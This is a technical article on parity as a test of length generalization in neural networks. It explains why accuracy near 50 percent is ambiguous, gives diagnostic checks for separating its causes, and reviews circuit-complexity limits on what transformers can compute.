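# Parity as a test of length generalization in neural sequence models, and how to read accuracy near 50 percent

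## The parity task and the test for longer strings

The parity of a string of 0s and 1s is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. For example, the parity of 10110 is 1 because it contains three 1s, and the parity of 1001 is 0 because it contains two. Computer scientists have long used parity as a hard case for restricted kinds of machine. Machine-learning researchers now use it to test whether neural networks that learn from short sequences still give correct answers on longer ones. Many networks answer perfectly on strings of the lengths they trained on, but on longer strings their accuracy drops to about 50 percent, the accuracy of random guessing.

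Parity is one of the simplest computations over a sequence. A machine with two states, Even and Odd, can solve it by starting in Even, changing state at every 1 and staying in the same state at every 0.

| Current state | Next bit is 0 | Next bit is 1 | Answer if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | 0 |
| Odd | Odd | Even | 1 |

On 10110 the machine moves to Odd, stays in Odd, returns to Even, moves to Odd again and stays there, so the answer is 1. The table doesn't depend on the length of the string, and two states take one bit of memory to store, so one bit is enough for a string of any length. Counting the 1s and then checking whether the total is odd also works, but it takes more memory. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that the count after *t* bits can be anything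 from 0 to *t*, which takes log₂(*t* + 1) bits to store. The memory needed therefore grows with the string, reaching nine bits for a string of 500. A network that counts must also approximate the remainder after division by 2, which is hard to learn because it keeps alternating between 0 and 1 as the count grows.

Computing parity is a form of state tracking, which means keeping a small summary of the input so far and updating it at each symbol. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) uses parity as the easiest of three state-tracking tasks. The other two are counting modulo 6 and following the order of three objects as they change places.

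Flipping any single bit of a string flips its parity. The sensitivity of a function at a given string is the number of bits whose flip changes the output, so the sensitivity of parity always equals the length of the string, the maximum possible. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) contrasts this with the majority function, which outputs 1 when more than half the bits are 1. For almost all strings, no single flip changes the majority, and the average sensitivity of majority over all strings of length *n* grows only like the square root of *n*. A rough reading of the input is therefore often enough to find the majority, but not the parity. A program that reads 499 bits of a random 500-bit string has a 50 percent chance of finding the parity, the same as a program that reads none.

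### Where the test came from

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made parity a standard hard case for neural networks in 1969. They studied perceptrons, which take a weighted vote over many small detectors, each of which depends on some of the inputs. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of university course notes, gives their theorem that a perceptron can compute the parity of *n* bits only if at least one detector examines all *n* of them. Averaging the vote over every reordering of the input leaves a polynomial in the number of 1s. Because parity flips with each added 1, this polynomial must change sign between 0 and 1, between 1 and 2, and so on up to *n*. It must therefore have degree at least *n*, which is impossible if each detector sees fewer than *n* bits.

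Networks with an intermediate layer escape this limit. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) tried parity on inputs of two to eight bits in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*. They called the task very difficult because the most similar inputs, those that differ in one bit, need different answers. Their networks solved it by counting the 1s. The first intermediate unit switches on when at least one input is 1, the second when at least two are, and so on. The output adds these units with alternating weights of +1 and −1, so three 1s give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and four give 0. They say a layered network of this kind needs at least *N* intermediate units for inputs of length *N*.

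In their four-bit run, training covered all sixteen possible inputs, 2,825 times each, which left no unseen four-bit strings to test on. Longer strings were also ruled out, because a network with eight input lines cannot accept a ninth bit. The experiment showed that gradient-based learning could find a solution at a fixed size. At about the same time, circuit theorists were using parity to prove limits on shallow circuits, and later proofs about transformers draw on that work.

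Papers on "learning parity" often concern a different task, hidden-subset parity. There the answer is the parity of only some of the bits, say the second, fifth and seventh of ten, and the learner must work out from examples which bits count. Ten bits allow 1,024 subsets, and every further bit doubles the number, so the difficulty lies in the search. In the whole-string task every bit counts, and the length of the string varies. Another variant, running parity, asks after each bit for the parity of all the bits read so far. For 10110 the running answers are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The function is the same as in the whole-string task, but a network trained on running parity receives a correction at every position instead of only at the end.

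### Rules for short strings and rules for all strings

A network learns parity from examples, each a string with its correct answer. The training range is the set of lengths among those examples, for instance 1 to 40. Length generalization means answering correctly on strings longer than any in the training examples.

Suppose a network counts the 1s in a string and looks up the answer in a table that covers counts from 0 to 40. The table gives the right answer for all of the roughly 2.2 trillion strings of up to 40 bits. It has no entries for higher counts, so it fails on a typical random string of 500 bits, which contains about 250 1s. A rule like this, which fits every training length but fails beyond them, is a length-specific shortcut. The counting network of 1985 is also such a shortcut, while the two-state machine is a general rule. The table and the machine give identical answers inside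 the training range, so no test on strings of up to 40 bits can distinguish them.

Training data on short strings do not determine the answers for longer ones. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) compares the problem to continuing the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which has infinitely many possible continuations. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) likewise notes that any finite training set leaves infinitely many valid ways to extend the answers to longer strings. For example, if the training strings have at most 40 bits, a rule that gives parity up to that length and any other answers beyond it fits the training data without error. Which extension a network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning the preferences that come from its structure, starting weights and training procedure.

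The data do narrow down the rule once the class of possible rules is limited. By a standard result, a finite-state machine with at most 40 states that agrees with parity on every string of length 0 to 40 agrees with it at every length. A machine with 41 states may not, because it can count 1s up to 40, stick there, and give the wrong answer on a string of 41 ones. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) contains a similar theorem, that two transformers computing with fixed numerical precision agree on all strings if they agree on all strings up to a certain length. This guarantee is limited in practice because it requires agreement on every string up to that length, while real training covers only a sample. It also helps with parity only if some transformer of the given kind computes parity at every length.

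### The networks under test

To face the test at all, a network must accept strings of any length. Three families of network do so, in different ways.

A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, processes all positions in parallel through a fixed number of attention layers. In an attention layer, each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions. Because an average ignores order, transformers usually add a positional encoding, which marks each symbol's position.

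A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and computes a new hidden state, a list of numbers, as a nonlinear function of the old state and the current symbol. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with a separate memory cell and gates that control what enters and leaves it.

A linear recurrence also carries a state forward, but its new state is a linear function of the old one, given the current symbol. This restriction lets computers process long sequences in parallel. Popular recent models such as Mamba (a state-space model) and DeltaNet are linear recurrences. In principle, the form suits parity well. Grazzi and colleagues give a version whose state is a single number *h*, which starts at 0, stays the same when the symbol is 0, and becomes 1 − *h* when the symbol is 1. On 10110 the state runs through 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, which is the running parity. But the update for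 a 1 multiplies the old state by −1, and the standard versions of these models do not permit a negative multiplier.

Recurrent networks and transformers differ in how many steps they can compute in sequence. A recurrent network takes 500 successive steps on a string of 500 bits, while a five-layer transformer takes five, the same number it takes on a string of ten bits.

### The Chomsky-hierarchy experiment

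The Chomsky hierarchy ranks formal languages (sets of strings) by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognise them. Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks to find where common neural networks fall on it in practice. Parity belongs to the lowest level, the regular tasks, which a machine with a fixed number of states can solve. In their version, the correct answer is "True" when the count is even, which reverses the usual convention but does not affect accuracy.

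At each of a million training steps, the program chose a length from 1 to 40 uniformly at random, then generated 128 random strings of that length. A full run included about 3.2 million strings of length 40, roughly three in every million of the 1.1 trillion that exist. A network that answers perfectly at length 40 has therefore learned some rule that works on unseen strings of the lengths it trained on, rather than memorising each string. The test measures whether that rule also works at lengths it did not train on.

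The score was the accuracy averaged over all test lengths, from 41 to 500. The researchers trained every configuration with ten seeds (random starting points) and three learning rates. For transformers they also tried five options for positional encoding: none; the original sine and cosine waves; the rotary encoding RoPE; ALiBi, which favours nearby positions; and the relative encoding from an earlier model called Transformer-XL. They reported the best score from all these runs because they thought it better indicated whether an architecture can learn the right algorithm at all. They counted a score of 90 percent or more as success.

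The table shows scores on parity in percent, where chance is 50. It includes a convolutional network, which slides small filters of fixed width along the string.

| Network | Training runs on parity | Best score | Mean and standard deviation over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 30 | 100.0 | 95.5 ± 14.2 |
| LSTM | 30 | 100.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Convolutional network | 120 | 50.0 | 50.0 ± 0.0 |
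| Transformer | 150 | 52.0 | 50.4 ± 0.7 |

Reporting the maximum favors the networks, since one good run in thirty counts as a pass. It also hides how inconsistent the plain recurrent network is. That network's mean of 95.5 with a spread of 14.2 is what nine perfect seeds and one seed at 55 would produce, so it can learn parity but does not do so every time. The paper's appendix states that all networks except transformers solved the regular tasks perfectly on every seed, but its own table contradicts this. The transformer's failure is more telling because it had five times as many attempts as the recurrent network, and the best of them ended two points above chance. Transformers of 5 to 25 layers, trained for 100,000 to 10 million steps, never scored above 52.0 on parity in any combination.

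A network that scores 100 up to length 500 may have learned the general rule, or only a shortcut that happens to work for 500 bits. Delétang and colleagues plotted the hidden states of a trained recurrent network along their main directions of variation. The states fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the parity so far and the last bit read, though two would have been enough. They attributed the extra pair to the symmetry of the problem, with the network also tracking the parity of the 0s. That is a different quantity from the last bit read, and the paper does not reconcile the two accounts. The discrepancy matters little for length generalization, because a network that keeps returning to the same four states applies the same update at the four-hundredth bit as at the fourth, just as the two-state machine does. A recurrent network with an added stack, a form of extra memory,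 also scored 100 on parity without ever pushing anything onto the stack.

The paper reports tests on strings of length up to 500 and states that success at arbitrary lengths cannot strictly be claimed without extracting the machine inside each network. On some tasks counted as solved, accuracy fell slightly as strings grew, probably because small numerical errors in the state add up over many steps. The paper interprets a low score as meaning only that its training procedure found no working solution, since other weights might still solve the task.

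### How later studies changed the protocol

Later papers reuse this design, often with the same string lengths. Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, train on lengths 1 to 40, test on lengths 41 to 500, and call this setup standard for regular tasks. Others also test on longer strings than they train on, but use different length ranges.

| Study | Training lengths | Test lengths | What the study reports |
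|---|---|---|---|
| Delétang and colleagues | 1–40 | 41–500 | Best accuracy over 10 seeds and other settings; 90 percent is a pass |
| Grazzi and colleagues | up to 40 | 40–256 | Accuracy over 3 seeds |
| Butoi and colleagues | 0–40 | 0–500 | Mean accuracy of 10 runs, and separately the best of 40 |
| Chung and colleagues | up to 60 | 100–1,000 | Longest length at which accuracy is still 90 percent or more, for the best configuration |
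| Pert and colleagues | 1–40 | 41–500 | Mean accuracy over 3 seeds |

These choices affect how to interpret a result. A mean over seeds drops when training is unreliable, while a maximum drops only when every run fails. Chung and colleagues measure performance as a length, which distinguishes a network that stays accurate up to 900 bits from one that fails at 100. An average over all test lengths partly hides this difference.

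Butoi and colleagues include the training lengths in their test, so about 8 percent of their test strings are no longer than the ones the network trained on. They also run two sets of experiments to measure separately two things that a single score would combine. In the first set, the validation strings, which are used to decide when to stop training and which model to keep, are as short as the training strings, so the result reflects the network's inductive bias. In the second set, the validation strings run up to 80 bits, and they take the best of 40 models as a measure of what the architecture can reach when the selection favours longer strings.

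Their main criticism of the DeepMind design is that the Chomsky hierarchy classifies machines that accept or reject strings, whereas Delétang and colleagues trained networks to turn one string into another. This objection has little force for parity, because a network that outputs a single symbol to mark a string as odd or even is already sorting strings into two classes.

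## What an accuracy near 50 percent can mean

The best transformer in the Chomsky-hierarchy study averaged 52.0 percent on parity for strings of 41 to 500 bits. A network that handles 99 percent of the bits correctly would average about the same, and so would one that makes no mistakes up to length 58 and guesses after that. The answer is a single bit, with no partial credit, so a score near 50 percent doesn't show that a network learned almost nothing, the way it would on most tasks.

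### Ignoring a single bit

A model that reads five-bit strings but never uses the last bit gives the correct parity for exactly 16 of the 32 possible strings. The strings form 16 pairs that differ only in the last bit, such as 10110 and 10111. The model gives the same answer for both strings in a pair because it uses only the first four bits. Their parities are opposite because one string has exactly one more 1 than the other, so the model gets exactly one of them right.

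This pairing works at any length and for any ignored bit, whatever the model does with the other bits, as long as the two strings in a pair are equally likely. They are when each bit is 0 or 1 with equal chance. A model that computes the parity of the first 40 bits without error therefore scores exactly 50 percent at length 41, the same as a model that answers "even" every time. On the majority function, by contrast, a model that reads 40 of 41 bits is still right on 93.7 percent of strings, because the missing bit matters only when the other 40 split evenly.

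Pairing also limits the accuracy of models that use a bit only some of the time. Suppose that flipping one bit changes the model's answer on a fraction *I* of all strings. On the remaining strings exactly half the answers are right, so the accuracy is at most *I* + (1 − *I*)/2 = (1 + *I*)/2. For a model to score 90 percent, flipping any given bit must therefore change its answer on at least 80 percent of strings. Even a true accuracy of 52 percent at length 500 means that flipping any given bit changes the answer on at least 4 percent of strings.

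The same fact makes hidden-subset parity hard to learn. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, point out that on uniformly random bits the parities of two different subsets have zero correlation. A learner that has found nine of the ten relevant bits scores 50 percent, the same as one that has found none, so its accuracy doesn't help it find the tenth. Most of their networks stayed near 50 percent error for a long time during training and then improved rapidly. Other measurements showed steady movement towards the solution while the error was flat. A training curve stuck at 50 percent is therefore weak evidence that the network is making no progress.

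### Small errors at every bit

Another model might read every bit and track parity with two states, but sometimes update its state incorrectly. Suppose it makes such an error with probability *e* at each bit, independently of the other bits. One error makes the final answer wrong and a second makes it right again, so the answer is right whenever the number of errors is even.

Let *p* be the chance that the state is right after some number of bits. After the next bit the state is right in two cases: it was right and no wrong flip occurred, or it was wrong and a wrong flip corrected it. The new chance is *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*, which equals 1/2 + (1 − 2*e*)(*p* − 1/2). Each bit thus multiplies the distance from one half by 1 − 2*e*. The model starts in the right state, at a distance of 1/2, so after *n* bits:

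accuracy = (1 + (1 − 2*e*)ⁿ) / 2

Cryptographers call the general form of this result the piling-up lemma. Mitsuru Matsui introduced it in 1993 for linear cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers. It gives the chance that the sum of several independent bits is even. Here, each bit records whether the model made an error at one position. If the error chance *e* varies by position, the power becomes the product of 1 − 2*e* over all positions. If the model guesses at even one position, *e* = 1/2 there, so the product is zero and the accuracy is 50 percent, in agreement with the pairing argument.

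The table gives the accuracy in percent for three error rates.

| Chance of a wrong flip per bit | Average over lengths 1–40 | Length 40 | Length 100 | Length 500 | Average over lengths 41–500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 84.0 | 72.3 | 56.6 | 50.002 | 52.4 |
| 0.1 percent | 98.0 | 96.2 | 90.9 | 68.4 | 80.1 |
| 0.01 percent | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 95.2 | 97.4 |

A model with an error rate of 0.1 percent per bit scores 98 percent over the training lengths, but at length 500 it gets almost a third of its answers wrong. The formula can also be used to calculate the error rate from a score. To reach 90 percent at length 500, a model can make at most one wrong flip in about 4,500 bits.

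If a model tracks parity one bit at a time and its errors are independent, it can make an error on at most about one bit in nine million to reach 90 percent accuracy on strings of a million bits. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) reports perfect accuracy up to that length for a model trained on strings of 16 bits. The model includes a step that pulls its internal values back to clean states, which is meant to stop small errors from growing as they pass along the string.

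Real networks need not make independent errors at a constant rate. If small numerical errors accumulate in the state, wrong flips become more common later in the string, and accuracy falls faster than the formula predicts. If wrong flips tend to come in pairs, they cancel, and accuracy falls more slowly. Measuring accuracy at two lengths tests these assumptions. If they hold, a network that scores 72.3 percent at length 40 should score about 56.6 percent at length 100, and a large departure means that at least one of them is wrong.

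### Scores a little above 50

A test uses a sample of strings, so a guessing model seldom scores exactly 50 percent. The standard error, the typical size of the chance deviation, is 50 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of strings, or 1.6 points for 1,000 strings. Reporting the best of several seeds biases the score upward. The highest score from ten guessing runs on 1,000 strings averages about 52.4 percent, so a best-of-ten score of 52 percent on such a test is no evidence of learning.

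Whether luck could produce the 52.0 in the Chomsky-hierarchy study depends on how many strings the test used. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by the same team that reuses the tasks and code, tested each network on 500 strings at every length from 41 to 500, or 230,000 in all. With that many strings, the standard error is only 0.1 point, and the best of 150 guessing runs would average about 50.3. If the original study used a test of the same size, its 52.0 is nineteen standard errors above chance. For luck to explain it, the test would have needed to be as small as about 4,400 strings, fewer than ten per length.

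The follow-up also includes something close to a control group, a type of transformer that learned a separate encoding for each position. The encodings for positions after 40 were never trained, so they were still random when the test began. On parity, the ten seeds of this network averaged 50.0 percent with a standard deviation of 0.1, as expected from 230,000 coin flips per seed. Transformers with no positional encoding averaged 50.4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the best seed scored 51.9. Their scores varied about eight times as much as sampling error would produce, so at least some of these seeds did slightly better than guessing. In the main experiment by Ruoss and colleagues, the best parity score for any encoding was 52.6 percent.

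A true average accuracy of 52 percent over 460 lengths can come from several different models. A model that is always right up to length 58 and guesses on longer sequences gets 18 of the lengths fully right and averages 52.0 percent. A model that tracks the running parity with a 1 percent error rate per bit averages 52.4 percent, though it would average only 84 percent over the training lengths.

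The lookup table for counts from 0 to 40 does a little better. If it guesses whenever a string has more than 40 1s, it scores 99.8 percent at length 60, because strings of that length rarely have so many. It scores 77.2 percent at length 80 and 51.4 percent at length 100, and averages 54.5 percent over lengths 41 to 500. This rule is a length-specific shortcut, but it scores higher than any of the transformers just described.

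Plotting accuracy at each length separates these cases if each point is based on enough strings. With 500 strings per length, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so a model that guesses at 460 lengths will score around 57 percent at its best length by chance. Averaging over ten neighbouring lengths reduces the standard error to 0.7 points, enough to show whether accuracy stays high for a few lengths past 40 or drops at once.

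### When 0s and 1s are not equally common

So far every bit has been 0 or 1 with equal chance. If 1s are rarer, a model can beat 50 percent without reading the input. The parity of a string is the sum of its bits modulo 2, so the formula for wrong flips, with the frequency of 1s in place of *e*, also gives the chance that a random string has even parity. If 10 percent of bits are 1s, a model that always answers "even" scores 55.4 percent at length 10 and 66.4 percent at length 5.

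This advantage shrinks quickly as strings get longer. With 10 percent 1s, the constant answer scores 50.007 percent at length 40. *Honest confidence sets under experiment-level failure* (2026) uses the same effect. It takes the parity of ℓ independent responses, each 0 or 1, whose chance of being 1 lies between τ and 1 − τ. The parity's chance of being 1 is within (1 − 2τ)^ℓ/2 of one half, so a modest number of biased responses yields an almost fair random bit.

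Rare 1s also undermine the pairing argument, even at longer lengths, because the two strings in a pair are no longer equally likely. Suppose again that 10 percent of the bits are 1s, and that a model outputs the parity of only the first 40 bits. At length 41 it is right whenever the last bit is 0, so it scores 90 percent. It scores 66.4 percent at length 45 and 55.4 percent at length 50. On a graph this would look like gradual, partial generalization to longer strings, although the model uses nothing past bit 40. With uniform bits it would score 50 percent at all three lengths.

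Testing with equal numbers of odd and even strings ensures that a constant answer scores 50 percent, but a model that ignores the extra bits can still score higher. If each bit has a 10 percent chance of being 1, odd and even strings are almost equally common at length 41, yet a model that computes the parity of only the first 40 bits scores 90 percent. The simplest remedy is to draw each test bit as 0 or 1 with equal chance. Researchers who want strings with few 1s can report beside each score what a constant answer and a model that ignores the extra bits would get on the same strings.

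### Scores far below 50

A model that scores 10 percent on a two-way question would score 90 percent if all its answers were reversed, so it is more useful than one that guesses. To be wrong that often, the model must have found the parity and reported it the wrong way round, since chance alone hardly ever gives a score below 45 percent on 1,000 random strings. The reversal can have a trivial cause, such as training data that label even strings "True" and test code that counts "True" as correct for odd ones.

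If a researcher reverses a model's answers at each length where it scores under 50 percent, a model that is only guessing will seem to do better than chance. With 500 strings per length, a guessing model's score is on average 1.8 points away from 50, so these reversals would raise its average score to 51.8 percent. The researcher should choose the reversal rule in advance and then check it on new strings.

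Some errors reverse the answers only at certain lengths. A model that computes the parity of the 0s instead of the 1s is always right at even lengths, where both counts are even or both are odd, and always wrong at odd lengths, where one count is even and the other odd. Lengths 41 to 500 include 230 even and 230 odd lengths, so the model averages exactly 50 percent even though it reads every bit and makes no random errors. In the formula this is the case *e* = 1, where the model updates the state wrongly at every bit and (1 − 2*e*)ⁿ alternates between −1 and 1.

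Delétang and colleagues suggested that one of their recurrent networks tracked the parity of the 0s alongside that of the 1s, so a network can learn to compute both. A network that answered with the parity of the 0s at every length would fail on half the training lengths, and training would discourage this. It is more plausible that the mistake would appear only on longer strings. For instance, a network could get the right answer by combining the parity of the 0s with the parity of the length, but lose track of the length after bit 40.

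### The scales that papers use

Some published parity scores are chance-corrected. This correction subtracts the chance level from the accuracy and divides by the distance from chance to perfect. For parity, the result is twice the accuracy minus 1, with accuracy written as a fraction, so a chance-corrected score of 0.4 means 70 percent raw accuracy and 0.04 means 52 percent. A negative score means that most answers are reversed. If a model makes independent wrong flips at a constant rate *e*, its chance-corrected accuracy at length *n* is (1 − 2*e*)ⁿ. This is a straight line when plotted against length on a logarithmic accuracy axis, which makes a constant error rate easy to recognise.

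In running parity, the model answers after every bit, and its accuracy can be scored in three ways. Prefix accuracy averages over all the answers, final-state accuracy counts only the last one, and whole-sequence accuracy requires every answer in the string to be right. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) compares all three on a state-tracking task. The table shows all three for a parity tracker with a 1 percent error rate.

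| Length | Final answer | Average over all positions | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 72.3 | 84.0 | 66.9 |
| 100 | 56.6 | 71.3 | 36.6 |
| 500 | 50.0 | 54.9 | 0.7 |

Whole-sequence accuracy is the lowest of the three in every row, but so is its chance level. A guessing model gets all *n* answers right with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which at 40 bits is about one in 1.1 trillion. A whole-sequence score of 0.7 percent at length 500 is therefore strong evidence that the model tracks the state, while a final-answer score of 50.0 percent on the same strings is no evidence of this. Average prefix accuracy, by contrast, can stay high after a model starts guessing. A model that is right on the first 40 bits and guesses after that has an average prefix accuracy of 98.8 percent at length 41, because 40 of its 41 answers are always correct and the last is correct half the time.

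The accuracy expected from guessing depends on the task as well as the scale. In the state-tracking task in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, a model must give the order of five objects after a series of moves. There are 120 possible orders, so guessing scores 0.83 percent. After 256 moves, the ordinary transformer scored 0.85 percent, about the same as guessing, while one version of the looped model, which reuses some of its layers, averaged 97.3 percent.

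Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, report that the looped model scored 55.7 percent after 512 moves. On parity, that would be barely better than guessing, but here it means the model got the final positions of all five objects right in more than half of the sequences.

Other papers report the longest length a model can handle. Chung and colleagues used the longest length with at least 90 percent accuracy. Wang and colleagues used the first test length at which accuracy drops below the midpoint between chance and perfect, which is 75 percent on parity, and divided it by the longest training length. The choice of threshold matters a great deal for models that make occasional errors. With a 0.1 percent error rate, accuracy stays above 90 percent up to length 111 but above 75 percent up to length 346. The second length is about 3.1 times the first at any small error rate. For a model that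 is perfect up to some length and then guesses, both thresholds give the same answer.

Length scores also have a maximum, set by the longest test sequence. Wang and colleagues trained on up to 16 moves and tested on up to 256, so no model could score above 16 times the training length.

If nine seeds guess and one solves parity perfectly, the mean accuracy is 55 percent, close enough to chance that a reader might dismiss it. In one test by Wang and colleagues, three seeds of a language model averaged 71.7 percent with a standard deviation of 42.7, and the best seed reached 100. The three runs differed too much for the mean to describe a typical one. Reporting each seed's accuracy, or at least the number of seeds that pass, avoids this confusion.

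Unlike accuracy, training loss depends on how confident the model is. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studies perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. In the paper's example, a model answers two-way questions with constant confidence *c* and is right a fraction *a* of the time, so the model's log-perplexity is −*a* log *c* − (1 − *a*) log(1 − *c*).

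A parity model that gives each answer a 50 percent chance has a log-perplexity of 0.69. One that is 99 percent confident and right 70 percent of the time has 1.39, twice as bad, although it is more accurate. At that confidence, a model must be right 85.1 percent of the time to match the first model's log-perplexity. Veličković and colleagues tracked many checkpoints (saved versions) of a language model during training on parity. They found that choosing a checkpoint by perplexity went wrong mainly when the test data differed from the training data, as it does when the test strings are longer. Researchers who choose a checkpoint by its perplexity on long strings may therefore discard the most accurate one.

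Loss can distinguish between models that have the same accuracy. Suppose two models both score 50 percent at length 41, but one gives each answer a probability of 50 percent and the other is 99 percent confident in every prediction. Their log-perplexities are 0.69 and 2.31. The confident model has learned a rule and is applying it at a length where it no longer works.

### Checks that separate the causes

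The table lists five models that can average near 50 percent on strings of 41 to 500 bits, and the evidence that identifies each one. The percentages are for uniformly random bits.

| What the model does | Lengths 1–40 | Longer lengths | Identifying evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses on every string | 50 | 50 | Fails at training lengths |
| Finds the parity of the first 40 bits only | 100 | 50 from length 41 | Flipping a later bit never changes the answer |
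| Looks up counts of 1s up to 40 and guesses above that | 100 | 99.8 at length 60, 51.4 at length 100 | Still right on long strings with few 1s |
| Makes a wrong flip at 1 percent of bits | 84 on average | 56.6 at length 100 | Running parity changes from right to wrong and back |
| Finds the parity of the 0s on strings over 40 bits | 100 | 100 at even lengths, 0 at odd | Odd and even lengths give opposite results |

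The first number to check is accuracy on new strings of the training lengths. If it is near 50 percent, the network has not learned the task at all, and its score on longer strings gives no information about length generalization. If it is 84 percent, the network probably makes frequent small errors, and the formula can estimate how many. It makes sense to ask why the rule stopped working on longer strings only if accuracy at the training lengths is close to 100 percent.

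A plot of accuracy at each length, with odd and even lengths in different colours, shows sudden drops, gradual declines and reversed answers. A drop to 50 percent right after the longest training length suggests that the network ignores some of the new positions or handles them wrongly. A decline that begins much later suggests a limit on the count of 1s or a slow accumulation of errors. Sorting the strings by their number of 1s helps to distinguish these two causes. The lookup table fails at a certain count regardless of length, so it is right on a 500-bit string with thirty 1s, while the tracker with a 1 percent error rate does no better than chance on that string.

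A more direct test, which follows from the pairing argument, is to flip the bits of a long string one at a time and record whether the model's answer changes. This does not require knowing the right answers. A correct model changes its answer every time. If flipping the bit at some position never changes the answer, the model ignores that position, and ignoring a single position is enough to explain a score of 50 percent.

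Running parity provides the most detail. A wrong flip reverses every later answer until the next wrong flip, so each switch between right and wrong marks one error. This helps most when final accuracy is near chance. At length 500, a tracker with a 1 percent error rate scores 50.002 percent, and it would take more than two billion test strings to distinguish that from guessing. Its running answers on a single string would contain about five wrong flips, compared with about 250 for a guessing model. Researchers can run the same test on a model that gives only a final answer by feeding it the first bit, the first two bits, and so on as separate inputs.

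Researchers need to train with several seeds because networks that perform alike on short inputs may differ on long ones. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) shows this for addition. Ten runs trained on numbers of up to 40 digits all reached a training loss near zero, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, versions of the model that divided their layers differently were all perfect on parity at the training lengths but differed on longer strings. Researchers who report the best seed can test it again on new strings, which are easy to generate. If the seed did best only by luck, its accuracy will drop back to about 50 percent.

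## Proofs about which architectures can compute parity

A network may score 50 percent on long strings because training failed to find weights that compute parity, or because no such weights exist. Proofs address the second possibility. Most of them compare the network with a circuit of logic gates, because computer scientists worked out in the 1980s which circuits can compute parity.

### Circuits with and without counting

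A Boolean circuit passes bits through a network of gates that contains no loops. Its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output, and its size is the number of gates or wires. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a task on strings of any length needs a family of circuits, one for each length. AC0 is the class of tasks that can be solved by a family of circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates, whose depth stays below the same constant at every length and whose size grows no faster than some power of the length. Each AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs.

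Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in 1984 that parity lies outside AC0. Their method sets some of the input bits to fixed values. A single 0 input makes an AND gate output 0, and a single 1 input makes an OR gate output 1, so fixing enough bits makes many gates constant and leaves the others depending on only a few bits. After several rounds, the whole circuit depends on only a few of the bits that are still free. Parity always depends on every free bit, so the circuit can't compute it.

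The simplest AND/OR circuit for parity has one AND gate for each string with an odd number of 1s, and one OR gate that combines their outputs. At length 40 that takes about 550 billion AND gates, and each additional bit doubles that number. Extra layers make the circuit much smaller. For 500 bits, a circuit can compute the parity of 23 blocks of at most 22 bits each, then the parity of the 23 results. This takes four layers of AND and OR gates and about 52 million gates. At length 2,000, the same design needs about 800 trillion. At any fixed depth, the number of gates required grows faster than any power of the length, but the theorem does not rule out a circuit for any particular length.

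TC0 is the same class with majority gates added. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. With some inputs held constant, it can check whether a string contains at least *k* 1s, for any chosen *k*. One layer of these gates finds the exact count, and a few more layers determine whether that count is odd, much as the counting network of 1985 did. Parity is therefore in TC0.

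The 1984 theorem shows that an AC0 circuit makes at least one mistake at some lengths, which would allow an accuracy of 99 percent. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, needed a limit on accuracy itself, because they study how well a transformer can answer without writing out its reasoning. They use a theorem that Johan Håstad published in 2014. On uniformly random strings of length *n*, a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with size *s* and depth *d* gives the right parity with probability at most

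1/2 + 2^(−κ*n* / (log *s*)^(*d*−1))

where κ is a positive constant. If the depth is fixed and the size grows like a power of *n*, the divisor (log *s*)^(*d*−1) grows far more slowly than *n*, so the advantage over guessing shrinks almost as fast as 2⁻ⁿ. Letting the circuit use random numbers does not help, since its accuracy is then an average over ordinary circuits. An AC0 circuit therefore barely beats guessing on long random strings. The lemma gives no value for κ, so it cannot show how long the strings must be.

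### How numerical precision decides the class

A transformer with a fixed number of layers resembles a constant-depth circuit, since longer inputs make it wider but not deeper. Whether it can count depends on how many bits it uses to store each number, as shown by two earlier results that He and colleagues cite. If the number of bits is constant, one pass through the transformer is an AC0 computation, and its accuracy on parity must fall to chance as strings get longer. If the number of bits grows like the logarithm of the length, the pass is a TC0 computation. TC0 contains parity, so this bound neither rules out nor guarantees a transformer that computes it.

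Precision matters because attention takes averages. If a layer weights all *n* positions equally, it produces the fraction of 1s, *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of 1s. The fractions for neighbouring counts differ by 1/*n*, which is 0.025 at length 40 and 0.002 at length 500. Telling all the counts apart takes about log₂ *n* bits. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in training, has eight significant bits, so it stores 251/500 and 252/500 as the same number. 32-bit numbers have 24 significant bits, enough to separate counts up to about 16.8 million. A network with 32-bit numbers has constant precision, so the AC0 result formally applies to it, but it still has enough precision to count to 500.

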